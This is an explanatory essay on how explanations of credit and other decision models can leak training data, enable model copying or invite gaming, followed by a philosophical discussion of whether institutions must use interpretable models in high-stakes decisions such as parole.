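A lender that explains its refusals also gives outsiders information about its model, and sometimes about the people whose records trained it. Outsiders could use this to expose those people, copy the model or raise their own scores without becoming safer borrowers. The size of these risks depends heavily on the type of explanation and on how many one person can collect.

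### How an explanation can expose a training record

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour has diabetes.

The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions for records they were trained on, since training pushes the decision boundary away from those records. Suppose a model turns a weighted sum into a probability of repayment, p, using the standard S-shaped curve. The gradient for a feature with a weight of 1 is then p(1 − p). When p is 0.99, the gradient is about 0.01, and when p is 0.6, it is 0.24. An attacker who sees a very small gradient can guess that the person was in the training data.

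Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could use a model's explanations to tell if a record was in its training data. They used six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. An attack using gradients did better than guessing on two of them, shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. Both datasets had hundreds or thousands of features, and both models had memorised a lot. The hospital model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones. On census data, where the model was 85% accurate on both training and new records, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on two image datasets, even though those models had memorised heavily, because gradients vary so much from one image to the next.

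Two related methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, leaked about as much as plain gradients or somewhat less. SmoothGrad and LIME did not help the attacker. The evidence for LIME is weaker because Shokri and colleagues tested it on smaller training sets, where attacks using plain gradients also failed on the shopping data. They suspect that SmoothGrad and LIME seem safe because of a flaw in how they explain the model. Both methods query it on artificial inputs, so they may miss the memorisation that affects decisions about real people.

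An attacker who already knew the model's error on each record gained nothing from the explanations. Explanations help an attacker most when a service releases only a decision and an explanation.

### Who is most exposed

Explanations that list influential training records are much riskier, because they show the user other people's data. A person's own record also tends to influence the model's output for that person. Shokri and colleagues asked for the five most influential records for each output and counted how often the person's own record was among them. The table shows some of the groups they compared.

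| Dataset and group | Share of dataset | Own record revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients, all | 100% | 63% |
| Children under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 70% |
| African American | 19% | 66% |
| White | 75% | 62% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 61% |
| Census, all | 100% | 21% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| White | 86% | 21% |
| Black | 10% | 16% |
| Under 20 | 5% | 1% |

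Unusual people were often more exposed, probably because a model has to memorise a record that resembles few others. But being in a minority did not always increase the risk. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data earned more than $50,000, so the model could learn that pattern without relying on any one person. The figure for young children is unreliable, since each training set of 2,000 records would have contained only about four of them.

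### Recourse and personal reports

Advice on how to get a model's approval can also reveal whether a person's data was used to train it. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how far each person was from the counterfactual they received. Training usually pushes the decision boundary away from people in the training data, so a long distance suggests that a person was among them. The attacker needed only one counterfactual per person.

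On home equity credit data, the best attack identified 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag 51 members and 10 non-members, so about five in six of the people it flagged would be members. Random guessing with the same false alarm rate would flag 10 of each. On census and diabetes data, no attack identified more than 1.6% of members at that rate.

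The 5.1% is the highest of 16 results, and that attack had to reverse the usual rule and treat a short distance as the sign of membership. The recourse method it targeted generates realistic people, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that these tend to resemble training records. Most people in the data were safe from the attack, but it could still identify a few with confidence.

Later results vary just as much. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that uses brain signals to predict whether a person's eyes are open. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, according to *SoK*, a review of 25 studies by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026). Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe.

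An explanation can also expose the person it was written for. For the lender in the previous section, whose applicants earn $50,000 on average, income contributes 2 × (income in thousands − 50) to the SHAP explanation. Anyone who knows the formula and sees a contribution of −20 can work out that the applicant earns $40,000. Attackers have also recovered inputs from the SHAP values of more complex models, though less exactly. In other experiments, they inferred a sensitive attribute that was missing from the data, because the explanation covered proxies for it. A lender should therefore protect a stored explanation as carefully as the application.

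### What privacy noise does to explanations

The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single person's record can change the results much. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. For example, a 10% probability could rise to about 11% with ε = 0.1, or 27% with ε = 1.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that if a recourse method meets this condition, an attacker's average success rate on members and non-members cannot exceed

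1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2.

This limit is 55% for ε = 0.1 and 82% for ε = 1. The guarantee at ε = 1 is weak, although real attacks may stay well below the limit.

The noise added for differential privacy makes explanations less accurate, especially for small groups. Suppose a lender tells applicants what share of similar borrowers repaid. One borrower can change the number of repayers by at most 1, and the usual method adds noise averaging 1/ε in size to that number. With ε = 0.1, the count is off by about 10, which changes the reported share by 1 percentage point in a group of 1,000 borrowers but by 20 points in a group of 50. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) also reports that minority groups receive noisier explanations. People in small groups may therefore have to choose between weaker privacy and worse explanations.

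A developer can add the noise during training or to the explanation itself. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that noise in the explanation makes it differ each time someone requests it. A refused applicant who asked twice could get two different sets of reasons.

Recent measurements of the cost disagree, partly because they measure different things:

- *Text classification.* In *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), a combined score for accuracy and explanation quality on news articles fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.31 under one method's strongest setting. Under its weakest setting, the score was 0.76.
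- *Faithfulness to the model.* *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that explanations stayed about as faithful as before, but that private training made the models less accurate. A faithful explanation of a worse model is still a loss for the applicant.
- *Image explanations.* Oksuz and colleagues cite tests of 15 explanation methods in which changes to the explanations cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while making them at most 3.3% less useful on average.

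Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, compared the features in private and ordinary explanations on COMPAS, credit card, census and student data. They measured overlap as the number of features in both explanations divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.39 to 0.87 for forests of 10 trees and 0.88 to 1 for forests of 1,000, while membership attacks did no better than guessing.

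High overlap between explanations doesn't show that the added privacy did little harm, because larger forests produced longer explanations, and two explanations that both list every feature overlap perfectly but give the applicant very little information. The cut-off values in the explanations also shifted noticeably, and the strongest noise reduced the accuracy of both the explanations and the models. Three of the four models had resisted the attack without any noise, so for those the developer would have accepted these drawbacks for little practical protection.

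### How explanations give a model away

A few explanations can be enough to copy a simple model. In the previous section, an applicant with $40,000 of income, two years of credit history and $12,000 of debt could win approval with $2,000 less debt, $3,000 more income or 1.2 more years of history. If the lender tells her all three, and she knows that it uses a weighted sum, she can reconstruct the rule:

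1. The three changes must be worth the same number of points. If $1,000 of income is worth 1 point, $1,000 of debt costs 1.5 points and a year of history is worth 2.5.
2. On this scale her score is 40 + 5 − 18 = 27, and she needs 3 more points, so the cut-off is 30.

These are the lender's own weights and cut-off divided by two, so she can now predict its decision about anyone.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradients are just as revealing. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so one query reveals them all. Building a copy of a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with 95% accuracy, took 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad gave practically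 no protection.

In these experiments, an outsider can choose the inputs and receive detailed answers. A refusal letter that lists two reasons reveals far less, and each applicant normally gets only one letter. Offering several different counterfactuals gives applicants more choice, but Oksuz and colleagues note that it also makes the model easier to copy.

### Secrecy against scrutiny

Milli and colleagues list three reasons why a company might want to keep a model secret: its commercial value, the risk of gaming, and the risk of leaking training data. The commercial reason is legitimate, since a rival that copies a model avoids the cost of developing it. But outside auditors would also want a copy. A consumer group could pool enough explanations to copy a lender's model and look for discrimination, but not if the lender blocked all copying.

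The case for keeping a model secret is strongest against competitors and weakest against a court or regulator, which can inspect it in confidence. The EU ruling on credit assessments takes this approach, leaving a court or regulator to weigh trade secrets against the applicant's rights. But confidential inspection would not have settled the public argument over COMPAS, because other researchers could not have checked the inspector's conclusions. When a model affects someone's liberty, its commercial value seems a poor reason to prevent such checks.

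### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Cryptography can give an applicant some assurance without revealing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system for this, using a bank as their example:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without disclosing them.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number. The bank combines this with a random number it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered versions of her application LIME will use. Neither side can pick versions that suit it.
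3. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs.
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The system saves time by proving that LIME's answer is the best fit instead of repeating the whole search inside the proof.

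This would stop a bank from making decisions with one model and explaining another, or from trying different LIME settings until race disappeared from the list. It would not stop every form of fairwashing, because a bank could commit to a model designed to fool LIME, run LIME honestly and produce a valid proof of a misleading explanation. The proof also does not cover approval rates, and the explanations can still help outsiders copy the model.

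### Improving the score or improving the risk

Companies often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published rule. Whether that would do any harm depends on why each feature predicts the outcome. Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and people with 54 points have a 12% risk of default while those with 60 have an 8% risk. The lender gives 6 points for owing $2,000 less and 6 for having a budgeting app. Debt affects whether people can repay. The app has no effect, but careful people are more likely to install it. If an applicant with 54 points installed the app to get the loan, their risk would still be 12%, whereas paying off $2,000 of debt would lower it.

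| What an applicant with 54 points does | New score | Actual risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 12% |
| Pays off $2,000 | 60 | 8% |
| Installs the app | 60 | 12% |

If the lender publishes the rule, people who pay off debt become safer borrowers and the lender is right to approve them, but people who install the app only look safer. Suppose 300 of these new app users join 100 careful users who already had 60 points. The lender expects 32 defaults among the 400 but gets 44, or 11%. It will probably raise the cut-off or stop counting the app, and the careful users will lose points they deserved.

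A rule based on causes of the outcome is safer to publish, because people who respond to it tend to change the outcome as well as their score. But lenders usually know only that a feature is correlated with repayment, and finding out whether it is a cause may take an experiment. Applicants can also fake a causal feature, such as low debt, by moving what they owe to a relative's credit card the day before they apply.

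Lenders could avoid gaming by using features that people cannot change, such as age. But those features give a refused applicant no recourse, and many are protected attributes or proxies for them.

Good evidence on gaming from real settings is scarce. Milli and colleagues mention gaming as a reason for secrecy but did not test it. The clearest case involves officials more than applicants. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines the poverty score that Colombia used to allocate social benefits. When local officials received the formula, an unusual number of households began to score just inside the eligibility threshold. The increase was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This looks like falsified records rather than changed behaviour, so checking the data might have prevented much of it. The case also shows that a formula kept from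 the public can still reach people with a motive to exploit it.

### Who can afford to respond

Publishing a lending rule can widen a gap between groups even when applicants respond honestly. Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants, and in each group the lender approves 100 and refuses 100 who are 6 points short. The lender then publishes its rule, which shows that paying off $2,000 of debt would make up the 6 points. In group A, 60 of the refused applicants can afford to do this, but in group B only 20 can. If they all do, approval rates rise to 80% in A and 60% in B, and the parity gap grows from zero to 20 percentage points.

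Nobody is worse off at this stage, and the newly approved borrowers are safer. The result is harder to defend if the points come from something that costs money but does not reduce risk, because group A is then getting approved just by spending money. If the lender reacts to the higher scores by raising its cut-off, people in group B who qualified before may no longer qualify, even though nothing about them has changed.

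Secrecy doesn't solve this problem, because wealthier applicants can pay advisers who have learned how the lender decides. Publishing the rule at least gives everyone the same information. The lender could then estimate how much people in different groups would have to spend on each way of gaining points, and stop awarding points for anything that is expensive and doesn't help them repay.

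## Is there a duty to use interpretable models in high-stakes decisions?

Interpretable models can be a good idea without courts, lenders and hospitals being morally obliged to use them. The debate involves three duties, and an argument for one often fails to support the others. A duty to use interpretable models limits which models an institution may choose. A duty to explain allows any model, provided the institution can give reasons for what it does. A duty to test outcomes requires the institution to measure errors and differences between groups, whether or not anyone understands the model.

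### Rudin's rule

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. Her main argument has three steps:

1. Post-hoc explanations of black boxes are sometimes wrong, and the people who rely on them can't tell when.
2. People facing high-stakes decisions need an account of the model that they can rely on.
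3. An interpretable model provides one, and costs no accuracy if it performs equally well.

Rudin defends the first step by arguing that if a tenth of a surrogate's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. That seems too strong, because if the surrogate predicts approval for an applicant who was refused, she can see that it has failed in her case. But when its prediction matches the decision, she can't tell whether it relies on the wrong features, as Rudin suspects ProPublica's model of COMPAS does.

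*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximate explanations can still help users understand a black box, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. That is plausible in a hospital, where the doctor and the patient both want the right diagnosis, but less so in the adversarial settings discussed earlier, such as when a lender refuses a loan.

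The third step also needs a small correction, because *No silver bullet* points out that people can't always read the best explanation off an interpretable model. Suppose a decision tree checks debt and then income, and rejects everyone with a low income whatever their debt. An applicant who follows her path through the tree will read "high debt, low income", although her debt made no difference. A program can quickly remove such redundant conditions from trees and rule lists, so this problem is a reason to add a computed explanation rather than to prefer a black box.

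Rudin also argues that judges need to know what a model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to account for it themselves, and she suspects many don't know this. A points table would make the omission obvious, but so would a published list of inputs.

The rule is hard to object to when two models perform equally well, because the interpretable one has advantages and is no less accurate. But it is difficult to establish that such a model exists, and a company that hasn't looked for one can truthfully say it doesn't know of any. Rudin therefore offers a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Companies would then have to try these methods, but not necessarily try hard, so a regulator would probably want outsiders to have the data as well.

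She accepts that the stronger rule could drive companies away if regulators applied it too broadly, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they then release to the public. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further than either rule and argues against using black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they are absolutely necessary.

### An interest in knowing the rules

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with the people subject to decisions. In Washington, D.C., the school system used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Vredenburgh argues that such people lose the ability to engage in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning around them, and contesting mistakes. Her argument runs as follows:

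1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions that they can't realistically avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all four premises hold, people have a right to an explanation. A supporter of outcome testing would attack the third premise, since evidence of unfairness might be enough without an explanation. For example, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several jobs that required personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint, although nobody had explained the rejections.

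Vredenburgh argues that most people don't have a lawyer in the family to help them. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score may not know that employers treat it as a sign of trustworthiness, or whether it is a reliable one. She therefore needs to know both the rule and the reasons for it. This argument is persuasive for people acting alone, but less so where an expert regulator tests decisions on their behalf.

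The fourth premise faces a dilemma, because simple explanations may leave out what people need, while detailed ones are hard to use and expensive to tailor to each person. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules at a high level and providing free experts to help people use them, much as caseworkers help people claim welfare.

Vredenburgh lets an institution keep a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that are only approximately true, which is the practice Rudin wants to end. This makes the right to explanation easier to satisfy but weakens it as support for interpretable models. The exception is high-stakes decisions that impose a harm, such as criminal punishment, or concern an entitlement. For these, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. Vredenburgh allows more abstract explanations for benefits such as jobs, where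 it matters mainly that applicants are equally well informed.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. According to a summary by MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Their position leaves room for narrower duties, such as one covering parole.

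Another recent objection is that some decisions rest on criteria nobody can write down in advance. A research funder may recognise an original proposal without being able to define originality. If it had to give true, checkable reasons, it might fall back on a checklist and choose worse proposals. This is a problem for Vredenburgh's argument, but probably a smaller one in lending, where the institution has already chosen a definite outcome to predict.

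### Explanation and the right to govern

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations to the whole political community, and only partly to the person affected. In his view, good results aren't enough to make governing people acceptable, because those in power must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern. Reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether these conditions hold, which they can't do unless the powerful can explain how they decide. He concludes that anyone who governs by algorithm must be able to explain how the algorithm decides.

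To defend the second premise, Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't tell that she is a constable, so it's doubtful that her order gives you any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

The explanations Lazar has in mind are mostly about procedure. Citizens should be able to learn which rules and data a system used, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. They should also be able to learn whether a trivial change to the input, or an arbitrary choice between equally good models, would have reversed the result. An institution could provide much of this information about a black box, and Lazar says explicitly that citizens don't need a detailed account of how a complex model works.

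Lazar does give one reason to prefer models that people can understand. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope is less self-determining than someone who makes the same decisions for reasons she understands, even if both lives go well. He thinks a community is likewise less self-determining when it relies on models that even AI scientists can't understand. He treats this as a loss that institutions should try to reduce, but he doesn't call for a ban on such models.

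The argument also depends on how much power an institution has. It applies clearly to a court, and quite well to a platform that controls what millions of people read. It is weaker for a small lender with many competitors, because Lazar's standards are less strict when the stakes are low.

### The wrong answer to question 19

New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in July 2016, after he had spent 26 years in prison. He had been convicted of second-degree murder for taking part, at 16, in a robbery that left a man dead. The board cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had committed no disciplinary infraction for ten years.

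The Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, traces the score to question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". An evaluator had wrongly answered yes. Rodríguez couldn't see the formula, so he compared his report with those of other prisoners. One man's score had fallen from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when an evaluator changed that one answer. A prison official then agreed in writing that the answer on Rodríguez's report should change too, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the same score and won parole anyway.

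Wexler points out that a mistaken input can keep someone in prison. The prisoner is often best placed to notice the mistake, but he has little chance of getting it corrected unless he can show that it affected his score, which requires knowing how the model uses each input. In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Wexler writes that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine and contest the system.

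Rodríguez's case is powerful, but it supports publishing the formula more directly than choosing a simpler one. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its developer published it. The developer could also have recalculated the score with the answer changed to "no" and told Rodríguez the result. That would have shown the effect of the mistake without revealing any weights, though he would have had to trust the company's arithmetic.

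The official's letter shows that understanding wasn't enough either. Rodríguez had convinced the person responsible for the assessment, but he still needed someone with a duty to correct it. Question 19 was also poorly designed, because it asked for an evaluator's opinion when the prison already had a disciplinary record. Some prisoners with recent violence had low scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

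### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

A serious objection to all these arguments comes from medicine. Lazar attributes it to the philosopher Alex John London, who published it in 2019. It has two main premises:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work for unknown reasons, if careful tests have shown that they work.
2. A less accurate model harms patients, just as a less effective treatment does.

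One argument against such a duty is that hospitals shouldn't give up an accurate black box merely because nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed otherwise. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar view from Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average results, even if it is opaque.

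Lazar accepts the medical example but denies that it extends to most uses of power. Doctors can test a treatment in a randomised trial, patients have good reason to trust them, and both want the patient to recover. A defendant awaiting trial has none of these protections. If a judge detains him because a model predicts another arrest, nobody will learn whether he would have been arrested again if released.

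This reply works well for courts but leaves much of the objection unanswered for hospitals. Even in hospitals, an accuracy score isn't the same as a trial. In a well-known case, a model for pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. That was true in the records because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers found the problem because an interpretable model showed the pattern. A trial could also have found it, but possibly only after patients had been harmed.

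Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". They reply that patients benefit only if doctors use the output well, which may be easier with a model they understand. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity as a problem when it makes a model less reliable in new settings or leads to worse joint decisions. On both accounts, evidence about results could settle the question, and a trial might find that doctors do better with the black box.

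In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. That distinction is sensible if doctors can catch the system's mistakes. They may often miss them, since people in the earlier experiments on loans and biographies often followed a model when it was wrong.

### Can institutions pursue the real goals directly?

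Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability deserves the attention it gets. Krishnan argues that people want it as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, which institutions can often pursue directly. If they can, being unable to interpret a model isn't a separate problem. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), which defends interpretability research, concedes that fairness metrics also serve many of interpretability's ethical aims.

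Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports Krishnan. Comparing approval rates reveals a gap between groups more reliably than any feature attribution does, and tests with matched résumés revealed bias that was missing from language models' stated reasoning. But direct tests can miss flaws that nobody suspects and mistakes about one person, such as the wrong answer to question 19. Vredenburgh could add that understanding the rules is part of self-advocacy, so no metric can fully replace that understanding.

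Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. As Lazar presents the objection, nobody really knows why people decide as they do, and the reasons they give are often rationalisations. Anyone who accepts human decisions anyway can't consistently reject an algorithm for being opaque.

New York's parole board is a good example of opaque human decision-making. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that in 40% of the interviews sampled, the board denied parole at least partly because of vague concerns about public safety. The board also turned down some people with low COMPAS scores.

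Lazar replies that a public body can explain its decisions without examining anyone's brain. It can say which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide. An institution that uses an algorithm should be able to give the same information. This answers the charge of a double standard, but the shared standard doesn't require an interpretable model. There is reason to ask more of algorithms in some cases, because one company's software can affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions and a program can often generate an explanation more easily than an official can. Comparing algorithms with human decision-makers could equally lead to stricter rules for the humans, such as members of parole boards.

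Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that understanding a rule doesn't show that it is justified. They distinguished models too complex to follow from models that people can follow but whose patterns make no intuitive sense. Simplifying a model addresses only the complexity. Developers also need to record and defend their choices.

ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a 'moderate risk.'* (2025) reports that, under Louisiana's parole law, a risk score now bars thousands of prisoners from seeking early release. The score is based on factors that prisoners can't change and ignores their efforts at rehabilitation. Knowing this lets a prisoner understand the main objection to the rule, but it doesn't help him improve his score.

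Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which both Vredenburgh and Lazar discuss, used a very simple rule that averaged people's annual income evenly across fortnights to check whether they had received too much in benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they properly claimed support. The rule was easy to understand but badly wrong. Once campaigners publicised it, people could challenge their debts without a detailed explanation of their own cases, and understanding the rule made it much easier to show that it was unjustified.

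### Two fewer errors per 100

Suppose a court has to choose between a points table that makes 30 errors in every 100 decisions and a black box that makes 28. The two disagree about ten people in every 100. Using the black box instead of the points table would prevent errors for six of those people but cause errors for the other four.

| View | What the court should do |
|---|---|
| Rudin's stronger rule | The rule doesn't forbid the black box, because the models don't perform equally well. |
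| Rudin's weaker rule | Make the seller report both error rates, then decide whether the difference is worth it. |
| Vredenburgh | Reject the black box if defendants can't understand how to comply with its rules, because it can cost them their liberty. |
| Lazar | Reject the black box unless citizens can check how the court uses it and on whose authority. A large enough benefit could override this, but he gives no figure. |
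| London, extended from medicine | Use the black box if tests confirm that it leads to better decisions in practice. |
| Krishnan | Compare the models directly on accuracy, fairness and other goals, with no extra credit for interpretability. |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Ask for the kind of reasons that judges have to give, and no more. |
| Selbst and Barocas | Ask the developer of either model to justify its inputs and design. |

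Part of this disagreement is about whether explanation matters for its own sake. Krishnan would find nothing important missing from a black box that everyone knew never made a mistake and treated every group equally. Vredenburgh would worry less about contesting errors, but people would still want explanations so they could plan their lives and have a say in the rules. Lazar would compare the machine to a wise dictator, whom people have reason to overthrow even if he governs well. No experiment can settle this part of the dispute, but real models make many mistakes, so in practice experimental results matter to everyone.

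The sides also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for interpretability, and none of them proposes an amount. The 2-point difference may not hold outside the test. Suppose mistakes in the records cause another five wrong decisions per 100 under either model, and the test missed them. The points table then makes 35 errors per 100 and the black box 33. If defendants who can read the points table get three of those five decisions corrected, and nobody can do this with the black box, the points table makes 32 errors and becomes the more accurate choice. The same is true whenever it helps people correct more than two decisions per 100. Good figures on how often people get such decisions corrected are hard to find, and Rodríguez's experience suggests it isn't easy.

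Rudin reports a related effect from her team's work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve predictions by much more. Although this is one project described by someone who worked on it, it shows why comparing models on fixed data can understate the value of an interpretable model.

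The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If the court tested both models on 500 past cases, the 95% confidence interval for the black box's advantage would run from about −0.8 to 4.8 errors per 100 cases, so the models might be equally accurate, or the black box might be much better. With 5,000 cases, the interval would narrow to about 1.1 to 2.9.

Rudin would make the seller prove that the black box is needed. She argues that the company has too little incentive to be careful, because it profits from the model while prisoners suffer from its mistakes. London's argument seems to support the opposite burden in medicine, where anyone who wants to give up accuracy should have to show what patients gain in return. But his argument relies on careful testing, so it doesn't support a seller who merely asserts an advantage. Rudin's position seems better for courts, because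 the seller has the data and the money to run the tests, and the defendant can't take his case to a court with a different model.

### What each duty can catch

The table compares the three duties, assuming that institutions comply with them honestly.

| | Use an interpretable model | Explain decisions | Test outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in one person's record | The person can work out its effect, if the model is public | The person can see its effect, if the explanation covers that input | Averages hide it |
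| Gap between groups | Needs a count of decisions | Needs a count of decisions | Visible |
| Misleading account of how the model works | Unlikely, if the model is public | Possible with a black box | Not covered |
| Rule with no good justification | Easier to notice | Easier to notice, if reasons for the rule are included | Visible only if it affects something measured |
| Main cost | Effort to build the model, and sometimes accuracy | Staff and expert help | Data on outcomes and group membership |

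Most of the philosophical arguments for a duty support the middle column. Vredenburgh and Lazar both allow for black boxes, so reaching Rudin's conclusion from theirs requires the further premise that no post-hoc explanation is good enough for the decision in question. The evidence on fairwashing and unstable explanations makes that premise quite plausible for courts and lenders, which may have a reason to mislead. The premise is less plausible for a hospital that has tested its system in a proper trial.

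An institution can also use one duty to decide when another applies. Vredenburgh describes how, under American discrimination law, an employer whose decisions show a suspicious pattern must justify the practice behind them. The employer doesn't have to explain every rejection. This approach suits job applications better than parole, where one wrong decision can keep someone in prison.
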